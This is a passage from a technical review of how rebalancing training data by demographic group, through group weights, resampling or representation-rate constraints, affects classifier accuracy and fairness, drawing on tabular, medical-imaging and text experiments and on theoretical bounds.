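| Adult, sex | 84.2 (11.5) | 84.4 (11.3) | 80.3 (7.9) |
| COMPAS, race | 62.0 (1.9) | 60.8 (0.3) | 59.2 (5.9) |
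| Communities (violent crime), race | 81.0 (4.1) | 78.3 (3.6) | 74.4 (3.9) |
| MEPS (health care use), race | 85.2 (7.5) | 84.6 (7.3) | 78.5 (4.3) |

On average, group weights lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points and group-and-label weights by 5.4. The first figure is small largely because of German credit, a dataset with only 1,000 records. Without it, the losses are 0.9 and 6.3 points. Group weights left the difference between the groups' error rates roughly unchanged in most of the datasets, but widened it in the two where the groups were defined by age.

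One can estimate each sex's accuracy on Adult from these figures. Women are about a third of the records and are easier to classify, because only about 11% of them have the positive label, compared with 30% of men. If the test data have the same mix, accuracy without weights was about 91.9% for women and 80.4% for men. With group weights, it stayed at about 91.9% for women and rose to about 80.7% for men, so overall accuracy did not hide a loss for either sex. Group-and-label weights lowered accuracy to about 85.6% for women and 77.6% for men, and women lost more than twice as much as men.

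Only part of that loss comes from equalizing the sexes. The group-and-label weights also raise the base rate of both sexes to 50%, so the model predicts too many high incomes for both. Reweighing doesn't do this, so its loss should be smaller.

The good results for group weights have one exception. On Bank, the weights reduced a logistic regression's accuracy from 70.2% to 53.5%. The unweighted model's accuracy was already oddly low, since the neural network reached 96.9% on the same data, but weighting also made the model worse at ranking people, reducing its AUC from 0.97 to 0.76. Group weights can evidently do serious damage in some settings, and here the damage showed in overall accuracy.

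Results for images are mixed. Tan, Hu and Zhang compared resampling with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets, using AUC instead of accuracy for the two medical ones. Resampling improved performance for both groups on two datasets and reduced it for both on two others. On another two, it helped the better-off group and hurt the worse-off one. On the last, it narrowed the gap between groups but lowered the better-off group's performance. The gap widened on the other six.

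Most of these changes were small, and the largest loss is hard to attribute to balancing. On FairFace, accuracy for the worse-off sex fell from 66.3% to 64.5%, but the dataset was already 53% male, so equalizing the sexes would have changed little. Tan, Hu and Zhang also used tuning to choose between balancing groups alone and balancing combinations of group and label, so the results don't isolate the effect of group shares.

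Two medical studies changed group shares without trying to equalize outcomes. *MultiFair* (2025) balanced its data by gender or by race, either copying records from smaller groups or discarding records from larger ones. AUC remained similar across the groups and was slightly lower when records were discarded. The test sets were balanced too, so this is weak evidence about performance in the original population. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added entire new data sources to an intensive-care model's training set and found no statistically significant relationship, for any group, between the change in the group's share and the change in its accuracy.

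## The view that group counts are often not what limits accuracy

If a group's accuracy stays the same when its share of the training data changes, a shortage of its records can't be limiting that accuracy. The model may already learn enough from other groups' records. Or the features may carry too little information about the label, in which case more records with the same features won't help. A representation-rate constraint would then neither lower nor raise accuracy much.

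### Fine-tuning at eleven allocations

The most systematic evidence is in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, by Anissa Alloula, Charles Jones and colleagues. They trained a model on a random sample of a dataset, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on further records. For each attribute, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

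The experiments used four datasets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, here coloured red or green, the model classified digits as odd or even. On MIMIC-CXR it detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, on HAM10000 it classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, and on Civil Comments it identified toxic online comments.

Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned nine models at each allocation and fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy against its share of the fine-tuning records. A slope of 0.1 means a group's balanced accuracy is about ten percentage points higher when all the records come from that group than when none do. In the three real datasets, slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14.

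The table shows some of the slopes, averaged over the two groups that each attribute defines. The last column uses them to estimate how much a group would gain if its share rose from 20% to 44.4%, the minimum for two groups at tau = 0.8.

| Dataset | Attribute | Slope | Estimated gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 0.129 | 3.2 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 | 2.3 |
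| Skin lesions | Location on the body | 0.082 | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.058 | 1.4 |
| Comments | Mentions race | 0.037 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or lateral view | 0.034 | 0.8 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.009 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.003 | −0.1 |

Balancing chest X-rays by sex or race would change a group's accuracy by about a tenth of a point. Balancing skin-lesion images by source would raise accuracy on the under-represented source by about thirty times as much. In each case the other group would lose a similar amount, which helps explain why overall accuracy hardly changed with the allocation.

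Even these estimates are probably too high for moderate changes, because a group's loss changed about twice as fast near the extremes (below 10% or above 90%) as it did over the whole range. However, the experiment understates how much a model needs records from a group that was absent from all its earlier training, because the initial training data for the models with a 0% allocation had included both groups. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the losses depended on the allocation about ten times as strongly as when they fine-tuned only the final layer.

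### Three common predictors of which groups gain

Analysts often expect extra records to help most when a group is rare, when the model does badly on it, or when one label is much more common than the other within it. Alloula and colleagues checked whether any of these conditions predicted the slope of a group's loss:

| Dataset | Correlation with prevalence | Correlation with initial accuracy | Correlation with class imbalance |
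|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.06 | 0.52 | −0.19 |
| Skin lesions | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Comments | 0.59 | 0.93 | −0.95 |

A more negative slope means a larger benefit, so the 0.93 means that the groups with the lowest initial accuracy benefited most. Only the two largest correlations for comments and the correlation of 0.52 for X-rays are statistically significant.

Contrary to the usual expectation, the loss on chest X-rays that show a support device, such as a pacemaker, did not fall as their share rose, even though they make up less than a quarter of the dataset. Alloula and colleagues conclude that none of the three explanations works consistently. That is fair, though on Civil Comments initial accuracy and class imbalance predicted the gains almost perfectly. That dataset has only six attributes, one of them a random split, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this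 result.

### Latent separation

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters only to the extent that the neural network separates that group from the other in its latent representations. The network converts each input into a list of numbers, its latent representation, from which the final layer computes the prediction. It separates two groups if it represents them differently even when their labels are the same.

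The digit experiment shows why this might be true. A network can ignore colour when it decides whether a digit is odd, so what it learns from red digits also works for green ones. But it can't infer from 1 and 3 being odd that 7 is. Accuracy hardly depended on the mix of colours, but it dropped sharply for low digits (those below 5) when the fine-tuning set had few of them, and for high digits when it had few of those. The measured separation between low and high digits was about twice that between colours, although all these groups were equally common and started with equal accuracy.

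Theorem 5.3 in the paper makes part of this idea precise. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The assumptions are:

- The network's representation is fixed, and only the final layer changes.
- The two fine-tuning sets differ only in their group shares.
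- Both models face the same test distribution.
- For each label, the distance between the two groups' representations in the test data is at most ε.

Write A′ and A″ for the balanced accuracies of the two models, and A′(g) and A″(g) for their balanced accuracies on group g. Then

|A′(g) − A″(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A′ − A″|

Among records with a given label, a group's chance of a correct prediction can differ from everyone's chance by at most ε. This holds for both models, so the group's accuracy can differ between them by at most 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by 0.2 points, the group's accuracy can differ by at most 4.2 points.

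The guarantee works in only one direction, since groups can be far apart without being sensitive to their shares. It is also loose. Alloula and colleagues calculated limits of up to 25 points for most attributes and over 50 for skin lesions, but no slope from final-layer fine-tuning was above two points. The calculated limits also aren't strict, because the researchers measured the distance one number at a time and averaged the results. Two groups can match on every number separately and still differ in how the numbers combine, so the distance that the theorem requires may be much larger.

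The correlations are therefore more informative than the theorem. When Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch, the correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and the measure of distance. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only 11% of the variation in sensitivity, but unlike the three common predictors, separation had a correlation with the expected sign in every dataset.

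To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, they added a penalty during initial training on chest X-rays that pushed the groups' representations together. Separation fell by 13% and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty reduced accuracy far more than the sensitivity it removed did. The results fit the hypothesis but don't rule out the simpler explanation that a network might respond less to any change in its data when it has learned less about the disease.

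### Choosing what to balance in radiology models

Developers can use latent separation to decide which attributes deserve a balanced dataset. Alloula and colleagues tried this with two radiology foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. The researchers passed chest X-rays through the two models, measured the separation between groups, and trained a new final layer on 16,000 X-rays.

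Both models separated images most strongly by technical attributes, such as the view or whether the scanner was portable. Age, ethnicity and sex came next, in that order. As the hypothesis predicts, balancing by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by view or procedure raised the average group accuracy by two to three points. Across all attributes, the correlation between separation and sensitivity was 0.60 to 0.95. This suggests that a hospital with mostly frontal X-rays and mostly male patients should collect lateral X-rays first.

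The method requires labelled records from both groups to measure the distance between them, and small samples make that distance look larger than it is. In the skin data, where the smallest group had only 60 images, even random splits had a measured separation above 0.25. The measurement is therefore least reliable for rare groups, which are the ones a representation-rate constraint is supposed to help.

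### When one group is harder to predict

Groups with equal counts can also have unequal errors because one group's labels are noisier. Borza and colleagues prove a result about this for a model with a single feature, x. A person in group g has the positive label if x plus random noise with standard deviation σ_g is at least θ_g. The classifier estimates a separate threshold for each group from that group's n_g records.

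They treat each estimated threshold as an average of n_g noisy values. On average, it then misses the true threshold by σ_g × √(2/(π × n_g)). Taking this as the measure of a group's error, the expected gap between the groups is

√(2/π) × ( σ_0/√n_0 − σ_1/√n_1 )

The gap is zero when

n_0 = (σ_0² / σ_1²) × n_1

If the standard deviation of the noise in group 0 is twice that in group 1, group 0 needs four times as many records for the two errors to be equal. In a training set of 1,000 records, that means 800 from group 0 and 200 from group 1, a representation rate of 0.25. A constraint at tau = 0.8 would forbid this allocation, since it allows equal errors only if the larger standard deviation is at most 1.12 times the smaller.

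However, the formula counts only the error from a misplaced threshold. Most of the error comes from noisy labels, which cause mistakes even when the threshold is exactly right. Suppose x is spread evenly over a range of ten units with the true threshold in the middle, and σ is 2 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. Perfectly placed thresholds would still misclassify about 16% of group 0 and 8% of group 1. With 800 and 200 records, misplaced thresholds add less than 0.1 percentage points to either figure. The eight-point gap would remain however the records were allocated, so this model supports the view that group counts aren't what limits accuracy more strongly than the theorem does.

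*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) gives some indication of how often groups differ in this way, using 2018 census data on the incomes of full-time workers in all 50 US states. In each of 400 settings, it compares how much a model could improve its predictions for two groups. The ratio between the two possible improvements ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. A ratio of 0.04 means that the same information was about 25 times as useful for one group as for the other.

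Experiments by Borza and colleagues suggest that the model itself is another limit on accuracy. They trained boosted decision trees on Adult, keeping the training size fixed while raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. Group performance changed little except at the extremes, and there were clear gaps by race, age and sex throughout. Using more and deeper trees narrowed the gap in true positive rate between the sexes and usually raised overall accuracy. The most complex models lost some AUC, but most of the gap had closed by then.

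They found a similar pattern in records of 48,612 intensive-care patients. They drew training samples of 2,000 patients, varying the mix of groups and choosing patients at random within each group. One mix of younger and older patients gave both age groups the same AUC, but when patients were grouped by ethnicity or by sex, one group had a higher AUC at every mix.

### A gap that came from the test data

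Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, investigated why such a gap persists. They trained classifiers on two large X-ray collections, NIH and CheXpert, with 0%, 50% or 100% women in the training data. They used one image per patient so that a few people with dozens of scans would not dominate.

In the NIH data, the classifiers detected a collapsed lung better in men than in women, even after training on women alone. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of each image, to test whether the gaps arose because breast tissue obscures the lungs, did not close them. In CheXpert, the classifiers detected the same condition better in women.

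Weng and colleagues then tested each classifier on the other collection. A large gap between the sexes appeared only in tests on NIH, whichever collection the classifier was trained on. The cause is therefore probably in the NIH images or labels, and the paper reports strong signs of wrong labels in NIH. Adding women to the training set wouldn't correct the labels used for testing. For some other diseases, though, the share of women did strongly affect performance.

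### Balanced data with a dependence left inside

A model trained on perfectly balanced data can still make very unequal predictions. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) analyses why, using causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. It mostly studies joint balancing, which uses the same weights as Kamiran and Calders' reweighing.

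Representation-rate constraints do not detect when a feature is informative for only one group. Suppose 1,000 patients are divided equally between groups A and B, half of each group has a disease, and the only feature is a blood test. In B, the test is positive exactly when the patient is ill. In A, it is positive for everyone because of a harmless trait that all members share. The representation rate and the statistical rate are both 1, so the constraints require no rebalancing.

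Of the 750 patients with a positive test, 500 are ill. A model without access to group membership therefore assigns a risk of 2/3 to every patient with a positive test and a risk of 0 to everyone else. Its average prediction is 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B, although the true rate is 1/2 in both. If it flags everyone with a risk above 50%, it classifies every patient in B correctly but only half of those in A.

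Adding more patients from A wouldn't help. If A makes up a fraction s of the data, the risk after a positive test is 1/(1 + s), which stays above 50% as long as B has any patients. Telling the model each person's group wouldn't improve accuracy in A either, because the test carries no information there. The model needs another feature that distinguishes ill members of A from healthy ones.

Schrouff and colleagues tested a version of this with MNIST digits and coloured noise. When the colour depended only on an attribute that happened to be correlated with the label, joint balancing improved results on images without that correlation. Accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, and accuracy for the worst-off combination of attribute and label rose from 38% to 84%. When the colour depended on both attribute and label, as the blood test does, accuracy for the worst-off combination was 0% after balancing.

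### How joint balancing can create a new dependence

In other cases, the weights introduce a new dependence. For example, a dataset might contain 500 women and 500 men, with half of each group having completed a training course. Among the women, 40% of those who took the course earn over $50,000, and none of the others do. Among the men, 80% of those who took the course earn over $50,000, as do 40% of the others. The base rates are 20% for women and 60% for men, and joint balancing moves both to 40%.

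To do that, it gives high-earning women a weight of 2 and other women a weight of 0.75. All the high-earning women took the course, so female course-takers count for more. High-earning men get a weight of 0.67 and other men 1.5, so male course-takers count for less. In the weighted data, 62.5% of women and 41.7% of men appear to have taken the course, although the true figure is 50% for both. Removing the link between sex and earnings has therefore created a link between sex and training.

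This can happen when the features are causes of the label, as the course is here. Schrouff and colleagues show that it can also spoil later corrections. If an analyst then forces the model's predictions to be independent of sex, the model must discard some of what it learned from the course, because the course now looks related to sex.

Group weights can't create this problem, because every record within a group has the same weight and the share of course-takers stays at 50% for both sexes. They also can't remove an unwanted dependence within a group, so the blood test misleads the model whatever weight group A has.

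Balancing the labels alone can undo a balance between groups. Schrouff and colleagues give a numerical example that fits a dataset of 1,000 patients, half women and half men. All 250 ill patients are women, and the 750 healthy patients are 250 women and 500 men. If an analyst gives the ill and the healthy equal total weight, women make up two-thirds of the overall weight, and the representation rate falls from 1 to 0.5.

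### Adding data from other hospitals

The evidence so far concerns changes to the mix within a single-source dataset. Hospitals that want more records of a small group often have to get them elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen study this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using 12 US hospitals with at least 2,000 intensive-care patients each. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital.

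As noted in the previous section, the change in a group's share did not predict the change in its accuracy. Tan, Shen and Chen also tried adding only one group's patients, but neither the number of patients added nor the similarity between the two hospitals' patients predicted the gain. They measured similarity by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart.

The choice of hospital still mattered a good deal. For Black patients, the best addition raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average, the median one raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. For white patients, the changes were +2.3, +0.7 and −3.4. Some of this spread is due to chance, since the best and worst of a dozen noisy results tend to be far apart.

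The gains for minority groups did track the mean discrepancy, which is the difference between the fraction of a group that the model labels positive and the fraction that is actually positive. Adding a hospital tended to help a group when it brought those two fractions closer together. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since a model that labels 30% of a group positive when the true figure is 20% must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. The discrepancy is also of limited use for choosing a hospital in advance, because to measure it an analyst must train a model on the combined data and test it on labelled patients, and the same test would measure accuracy directly.

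The samples behind the null result for shares and counts were small, so a moderate benefit from greater representation could easily have gone unnoticed. Each test used 400 patients, so a group with 5% of a hospital's patients had about 20 people in the test, and one changed prediction moved the group's accuracy by five points. In a second dataset, MIMIC-IV, accuracy for Black patients in urgent care fell by 4.2 points after an addition, but the urgent-care data contained only 17 Black patients. Adding a hospital also changes the mix of illnesses, treatments and recording habits, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the group's share the way the eleven allocations do.

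### Groups that do need more records

Some groups clearly benefit from more data, which is the obvious objection to this view. The non-white people missing from the Framingham Heart Study are one example. The experiments in this section suggest which other groups are likely to benefit.

Group counts are most likely to matter for groups that a model represents differently. On HAM10000, accuracy on images from one source was almost ten points lower when the fine-tuning set had no images from that source. Demographic attributes can matter as well as technical ones. Sex had a slope of 0.058 for skin lesions but 0.004 for chest X-rays, so a finding about women in one medical task doesn't carry over to another. Comments that mention sexual orientation make up only 3% of Civil Comments, and they had the second-largest slope in the table.

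Group counts also matter when a group is almost absent from the data, since accuracy was on average most sensitive to a group's share near 0%. Rolf and colleagues similarly found that accuracy changes steeply when a group's share is near either extreme and little in between. Raising a group's share from 1% to 10% may therefore improve accuracy more than raising it from 35% to the 44.4% that a constraint at tau = 0.8 requires.

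Rare combinations of group and label can need more records even when the groups are equal in size. In the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, about half of the women and 7% of the men have blond hair, so a constraint that only equalized the sexes would leave blond men at about 3.5% of the photographs. When Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair, balancing the training data jointly by sex and hair color raised accuracy for the combination with the lowest accuracy from 31% to 67%, and overall accuracy from 79% to 84%, on test data balanced the same way.

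Wu and colleagues' deepfake detectors are the strongest recent counterexample to this view. At a threshold that wrongly flags one real video in a thousand, balanced training raised the share of fakes that the TALL detector caught from 68% to 90%. Its measured disparity in false alarms between demographic groups fell from 49% to 27%. The balanced test set and the detectors' reliance on differences between the people in real and fake videos may have inflated these gains, but they are too large to be consistent with a general claim that group shares don't matter.

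A null result for a broad group may also hide a subgroup that needs more data. Alloula and colleagues divided X-ray patients into white and non-white, and point out that ethnicity can still matter when results are insensitive to this split. If nearly all the non-white patients are Black or Asian, changing the non-white share barely tests whether more data would help Native American patients.

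## Does the constraint change the best possible classifier?

With unlimited data, every group would have enough records, so balancing could affect accuracy only by changing the rule that a model should learn. Whether balancing changes that rule depends mainly on whether the model takes group membership as an input.

The most accurate possible classifier, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, predicts a positive label whenever the probability of a positive label given its inputs is above 1/2. A constraint on group shares therefore changes this classifier only if it moves some of those probabilities across 1/2.

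### Models that take the group as an input

Group weights multiply the probability of every record in group z by the same factor, w. Among members of the group with features x, the weighted probability of a positive label is

w × P(x, z, Y = 1) / ( w × P(x, z, Y = 1) + w × P(x, z, Y = 0) )

The factor w cancels, so P(Y = 1 | x, z) is the same as before weighting. A model flexible enough to learn these probabilities learns the same rule at any tau and loses no accuracy overall or for either group.

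Discarding or copying records at random within each group has the same result. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version. If a record's chance of entering the data depends only on its group, or only on its features, the best group-aware classifier for the selected data is also the best for the full population. This result does not cover group-and-label weights, because they depend on the label and shift the log-odds as described earlier. The maximum-entropy method can also change the best rule, because it alters the mix of records within each group.

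This probably explains why balancing Adult by sex didn't reduce accuracy in Celis and colleagues' experiments. They define a classifier as a function of both the features and the group, so their decision tree could split on sex. The two-point loss on large COMPAS needs another explanation, such as limited data.

### Models that do not take the group as an input

For a model that leaves the group out (a group-blind model), the relevant probability is a mixture of the groups' own rates:

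P(Y = 1 | x) = P(A | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, A) + P(B | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, B)

Group weights leave those rates alone but change P(A | x), the fraction of people with features x who belong to A.

Take a feature value that is equally common in both groups. Among people who have it, 80% of those in A and 40% of those in B have the positive label. If A makes up 20% of the data, the mixture is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the best prediction is negative. With equal shares the mixture is 0.60, so the best prediction becomes positive. The change affects accuracy among people with this feature value as follows:

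| | Trained on original data (predicts negative) | Trained on balanced data (predicts positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for A | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy for B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy in the original population (20% A) | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy in a balanced population (50% A) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Balancing lowers accuracy in the original population by four percentage points, although accuracy rises by 60 points for A and falls by 20 for B. A model with the group as an input would predict positive for A and negative for B, and would be right 64% of the time in that population. Leaving the group out therefore lowers accuracy by 12 points before any balancing, three times the further drop from balancing.

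A prediction can flip only if the two groups' rates lie on opposite sides of the cutoff. If the rate in B were 60% instead of 40%, the best prediction would be positive whatever each group's share of the data. A clinic that flags anyone with a risk above 30% would also flag everyone with this feature value both before and after balancing.

How often groups differ in this way depends on the task. Pfohl and colleagues trained models on US census data with and without race and ethnicity as inputs. Adding these inputs improved predictions of whether someone has public health insurance for nearly every group, but the improvements were smaller for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. Balancing by race can therefore reduce the performance of a group-blind income model less, because its features already contain most of the relevant information.

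The weights also have little effect when the features make a person's group nearly certain. If a feature value is 1,000 times as common in A as in B, about 99.6% of the people with it belong to A at the original shares and 99.9% at equal shares. The mixture is practically the same as A's own rate in both cases.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Alloula and colleagues that groups were more sensitive to their shares of the training data when a network separated them more clearly. But while clear separation helps keep the groups' weights from changing the best possible rule, it also means that a model learns little about one group from the other's records. That limitation disappears with unlimited data, so much of the sensitivity they measured probably came from limited data.

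### Why the cost rises in steps

As A's share of the data grows, the prediction in the example stays negative until A reaches 25%, where the mixture is exactly 0.5 and the representation rate is 1/3. Balancing lowers accuracy only if it raises the rate above 1/3, and the loss is then the full four points.

Other feature values flip at other rates. Suppose the positive rate is a in group A and b in group B, with a above 0.5 and b below it, and the feature value is r times as common in A as in B. The prediction flips when the ratio of A's share to B's reaches

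(0.5 − b) / ( r × (a − 0.5) )

The table gives some cases with r = 1 and A at 20% of the original population:

| Positive rate in A | Positive rate in B | Original mixture | Flips at a representation rate of | Accuracy lost among people with this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 4 points |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 28 points |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | no flip by parity | 0 |
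| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | never | 0 |

If each row describes a tenth of each group, a constraint at tau = 0.8 lowers overall accuracy by 2.4 points, and one at tau = 1 lowers it by 5.2. The later flips reduce accuracy more because the original mixture was further from 1/2, so the original prediction was more often right.

With continuous features, the steps can merge into a smooth curve. In Pan and colleagues' simplified model, for instance, group accuracies vary continuously with the training shares. A small change in shares then lowers accuracy very little, because it changes only predictions whose probability was already close to 1/2.

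### A limit on the loss

There is a simple limit on how much accuracy the original population can lose. Let s be A's original share and s′ its larger share after balancing. A classifier's overall accuracy is s times its accuracy on A plus (1 − s) times its accuracy on B. If the share changes from s to s′ and the classifier stays the same, its overall accuracy changes by

(s′ − s) × (accuracy on A − accuracy on B)

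*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) states this relationship for average loss instead of accuracy.

Call the best classifier for the original shares "old" and the best one for the balanced shares "new". Let g and g′ be their accuracies on A minus their accuracies on B. On the original population, the old classifier is better by some amount L, which can't be negative because it is the best one there. On the balanced population, the new classifier is better by some amount W, which can't be negative either. Moving from the original population to the balanced one therefore turns a deficit of L for the new classifier into a lead of W. By the formula above, the same move changes the new classifier's accuracy by (s′ − s) × g′ and the old one's by (s′ − s) × g, so

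L + W = (s′ − s) × (g′ − g)

Since W is at least zero, the accuracy lost, L, is at most the change in A's share times the change in the accuracy gap between the groups.

In the example, A's share rises by 0.3 and the gap changes by 0.8, from −0.4 to +0.4, so the limit is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The actual loss is 0.04. The remaining 0.20 is the gain in the balanced population, from 0.40 to 0.60.

The equation also implies that giving A more weight can't reduce A's accuracy when data are unlimited. A's accuracy can't fall relative to B's, because L + W is never negative. So if A's accuracy fell, B's would fall at least as much, and the old classifier would then beat the new one on the balanced population too.

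Kim and colleagues use the same pair of comparisons for a special case, in which a feature always matches the label in one group and always contradicts it in the other. They prove that if the groups' losses are equal when their shares of the training data are equal, the gap between the losses can't shrink as the shares become more unequal. They also ran a simulation with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, without giving it group labels. When the two larger of four groups made up 90% of the training data, accuracy was about 31% for the worst-off group and averaged about 66% across the four.

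The limit can help explain the MEPS results of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in which group weights lowered accuracy by 0.6 points but changed the gap between the groups' error rates by only 0.2 points. Equalizing two groups changes a group's share by less than one half, so the limit is 0.1 points if the same group stayed ahead. Most of the loss therefore probably didn't come from a change in the best classifier.

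### Models too simple for the data

A model can take the group as an input and still behave like a group-blind one. Suppose half of each group has some feature, and the positive rates are:

| Group | Feature | Positive rate | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.8 | positive |
| A | no | 0.2 | negative |
| B | yes | 0.4 | negative |
| B | no | 0.6 | positive |

A simple rule could add some points for having the feature and some for belonging to A, then predict positive if the total is above a cutoff. The feature has to count in the same direction for both groups, so the rule must get at least one of the four rows wrong. At the original shares, a wrong prediction for a row of A lowers overall accuracy by 6 percentage points and one for a row of B lowers it by 8, so the best rule of this kind gets a row of A wrong. With equal shares, the reductions are 15 and 5, so the best rule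 gets a row of B wrong.

Balancing therefore lowers the simple rule's accuracy in the original population from 58% to 56%. The switch again happens at a representation rate of 1/3. A model that could treat the feature differently in each group would be 64% accurate regardless of the groups' shares.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, analyse this for models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. With unlimited data, the extra loss from training at the wrong shares, including the penalty, is at most

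constant × G² × (s′ − s)²

G measures how differently the two groups' losses respond to small changes in the best model for the original population. If the same model is best for both groups, G is zero and the shares don't matter. The limit is proportional to the square of the change in share, so a constraint at tau = 0.8, which raises A from 20% to 44.4%, has a limit about a third lower than full parity does.

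Limited data can have a similar effect. In the census experiments of Pfohl and colleagues, the income model's risk estimates were poorly calibrated for the group labelled "Other". Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group reduced the problem. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group may have had too few records for the single model to fit it well.

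### The cost of requiring equal outcomes

Constraints on outcomes can reduce accuracy even for a perfectly flexible model that takes the group as an input. *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2018) shows that the best classifier under such a constraint no longer uses one cutoff for everybody. When the group is an input, each group gets its own cutoff, as in the result of Yang, Chang and Chen described earlier.

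Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, equalize the rates of positive predictions by using a different probability cutoff for each group. The cutoff is 1/2 + t/(2 × group share) for the group with more positive predictions and 1/2 − t/(2 × group share) for the other, where t grows as the constraint becomes stricter.

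If everyone had the earlier feature value, the group-aware classifier would predict positive for everyone in A and negative for everyone in B, and would be right 64% of the time. If it had to have equal positive rates across the groups, its best option in the original population would be to predict negative for everyone, which is right 52% of the time. This outcome constraint lowers its accuracy by 12 points, whereas a constraint on group shares doesn't lower it at all.

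Menon and Williamson point out that an outcome constraint doesn't lower the best possible accuracy if the best unconstrained classifier already meets it. In one of their illustrations, a single feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, everyone above 0 has the positive label, and everyone above some value t belongs to one group. At t = 0, the best classifier has a statistical rate of zero. At t = 0.5, it predicts positive for everyone in the upper group and a third of the lower one, so requiring a statistical rate of up to 1/3 would not reduce accuracy.

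Asiaee and Aryan compared both kinds of constraint on real data, using logistic regressions whose listed features did not include the sensitive attribute. They trained on data in which the smaller group made up 10% of the records, and tested on data with equal groups:

| Training method | Accuracy on Adult (sex) | Accuracy on COMPAS (race) |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 82.8% | 65.2% |
| Group weights for equal shares | 83.0% | 66.5% |
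| Group weights and equal positive rates | 78.5% | 61.8% |

Group weights changed accuracy by 0.2 and 1.3 points, and also requiring equal positive rates lowered it by 4.5 and 4.7 points. Because the test groups were equal, the first comparison shows how much accuracy balancing gains in a balanced population. It doesn't measure the loss of accuracy in the original population.

The accuracy lost by requiring equal outcomes on Adult is also somewhat overstated. About 11% of women and 30% of men have high incomes, so a classifier that never predicts a high income would be right about 79% of the time on this test and would satisfy the outcome constraint perfectly. The smallest possible loss is therefore at most about four percentage points.

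Asiaee and Aryan recommend correcting the group shares before measuring how much an outcome constraint reduces accuracy. Otherwise the constraint may appear to improve accuracy because it makes up for the wrong shares. The advice is sensible, but their demonstration of it is weak. With 1,000 records from Adult, 5% of them women, a fairness penalty raised accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%, but a classifier that never predicts a high income would be more accurate than either. In another of their experiments, ordinary training on 1,000 records with only 1% women reached 82.3%.

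### An experiment that would settle the question for a given task

An analyst could check whether balancing changes the best classifier for a particular task by training a flexible model with and without the group as an input, on both the original data and a version weighted to balance the groups. All four models should be tested on the same data, with the original mix of groups. If balancing lowers accuracy only when the model does not have the group as an input, the changed mix of groups is the likely cause.

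If accuracy also falls when the group is an input, the model may be too simple or there may be too little data. The analyst can test the first explanation by training a separate model for each group. Group weights then only multiply each model's total loss by a constant, so they can't change what it learns unless there is a regularization penalty. To test the second, the analyst can repeat the comparison on increasingly large datasets. A drop in accuracy caused by limited data should shrink toward zero, whereas one caused by a change in the best classifier should level off above zero.

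Another check takes less work because it doesn't require training on balanced data. Menon and Williamson build fair classifiers by estimating the probabilities of the label and of the group separately and then combining them. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) similarly estimates the smallest loss of accuracy that outcome constraints can cause, using a probability for each record instead of yes/no labels.

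For a constraint on group shares, the analyst would estimate P(A | x) and each group's positive rate at every x. Raising A's share from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds that a person belongs to A by four. Weighting the groups' positive rates by these new odds gives each record's new probability of being positive. If the new probability is on the other side of 1/2 from the original probability p, the expected loss on that record is |1 − 2p|. Records with estimates close to 1/2 may be put on the wrong side, but they also contribute the least to the loss.

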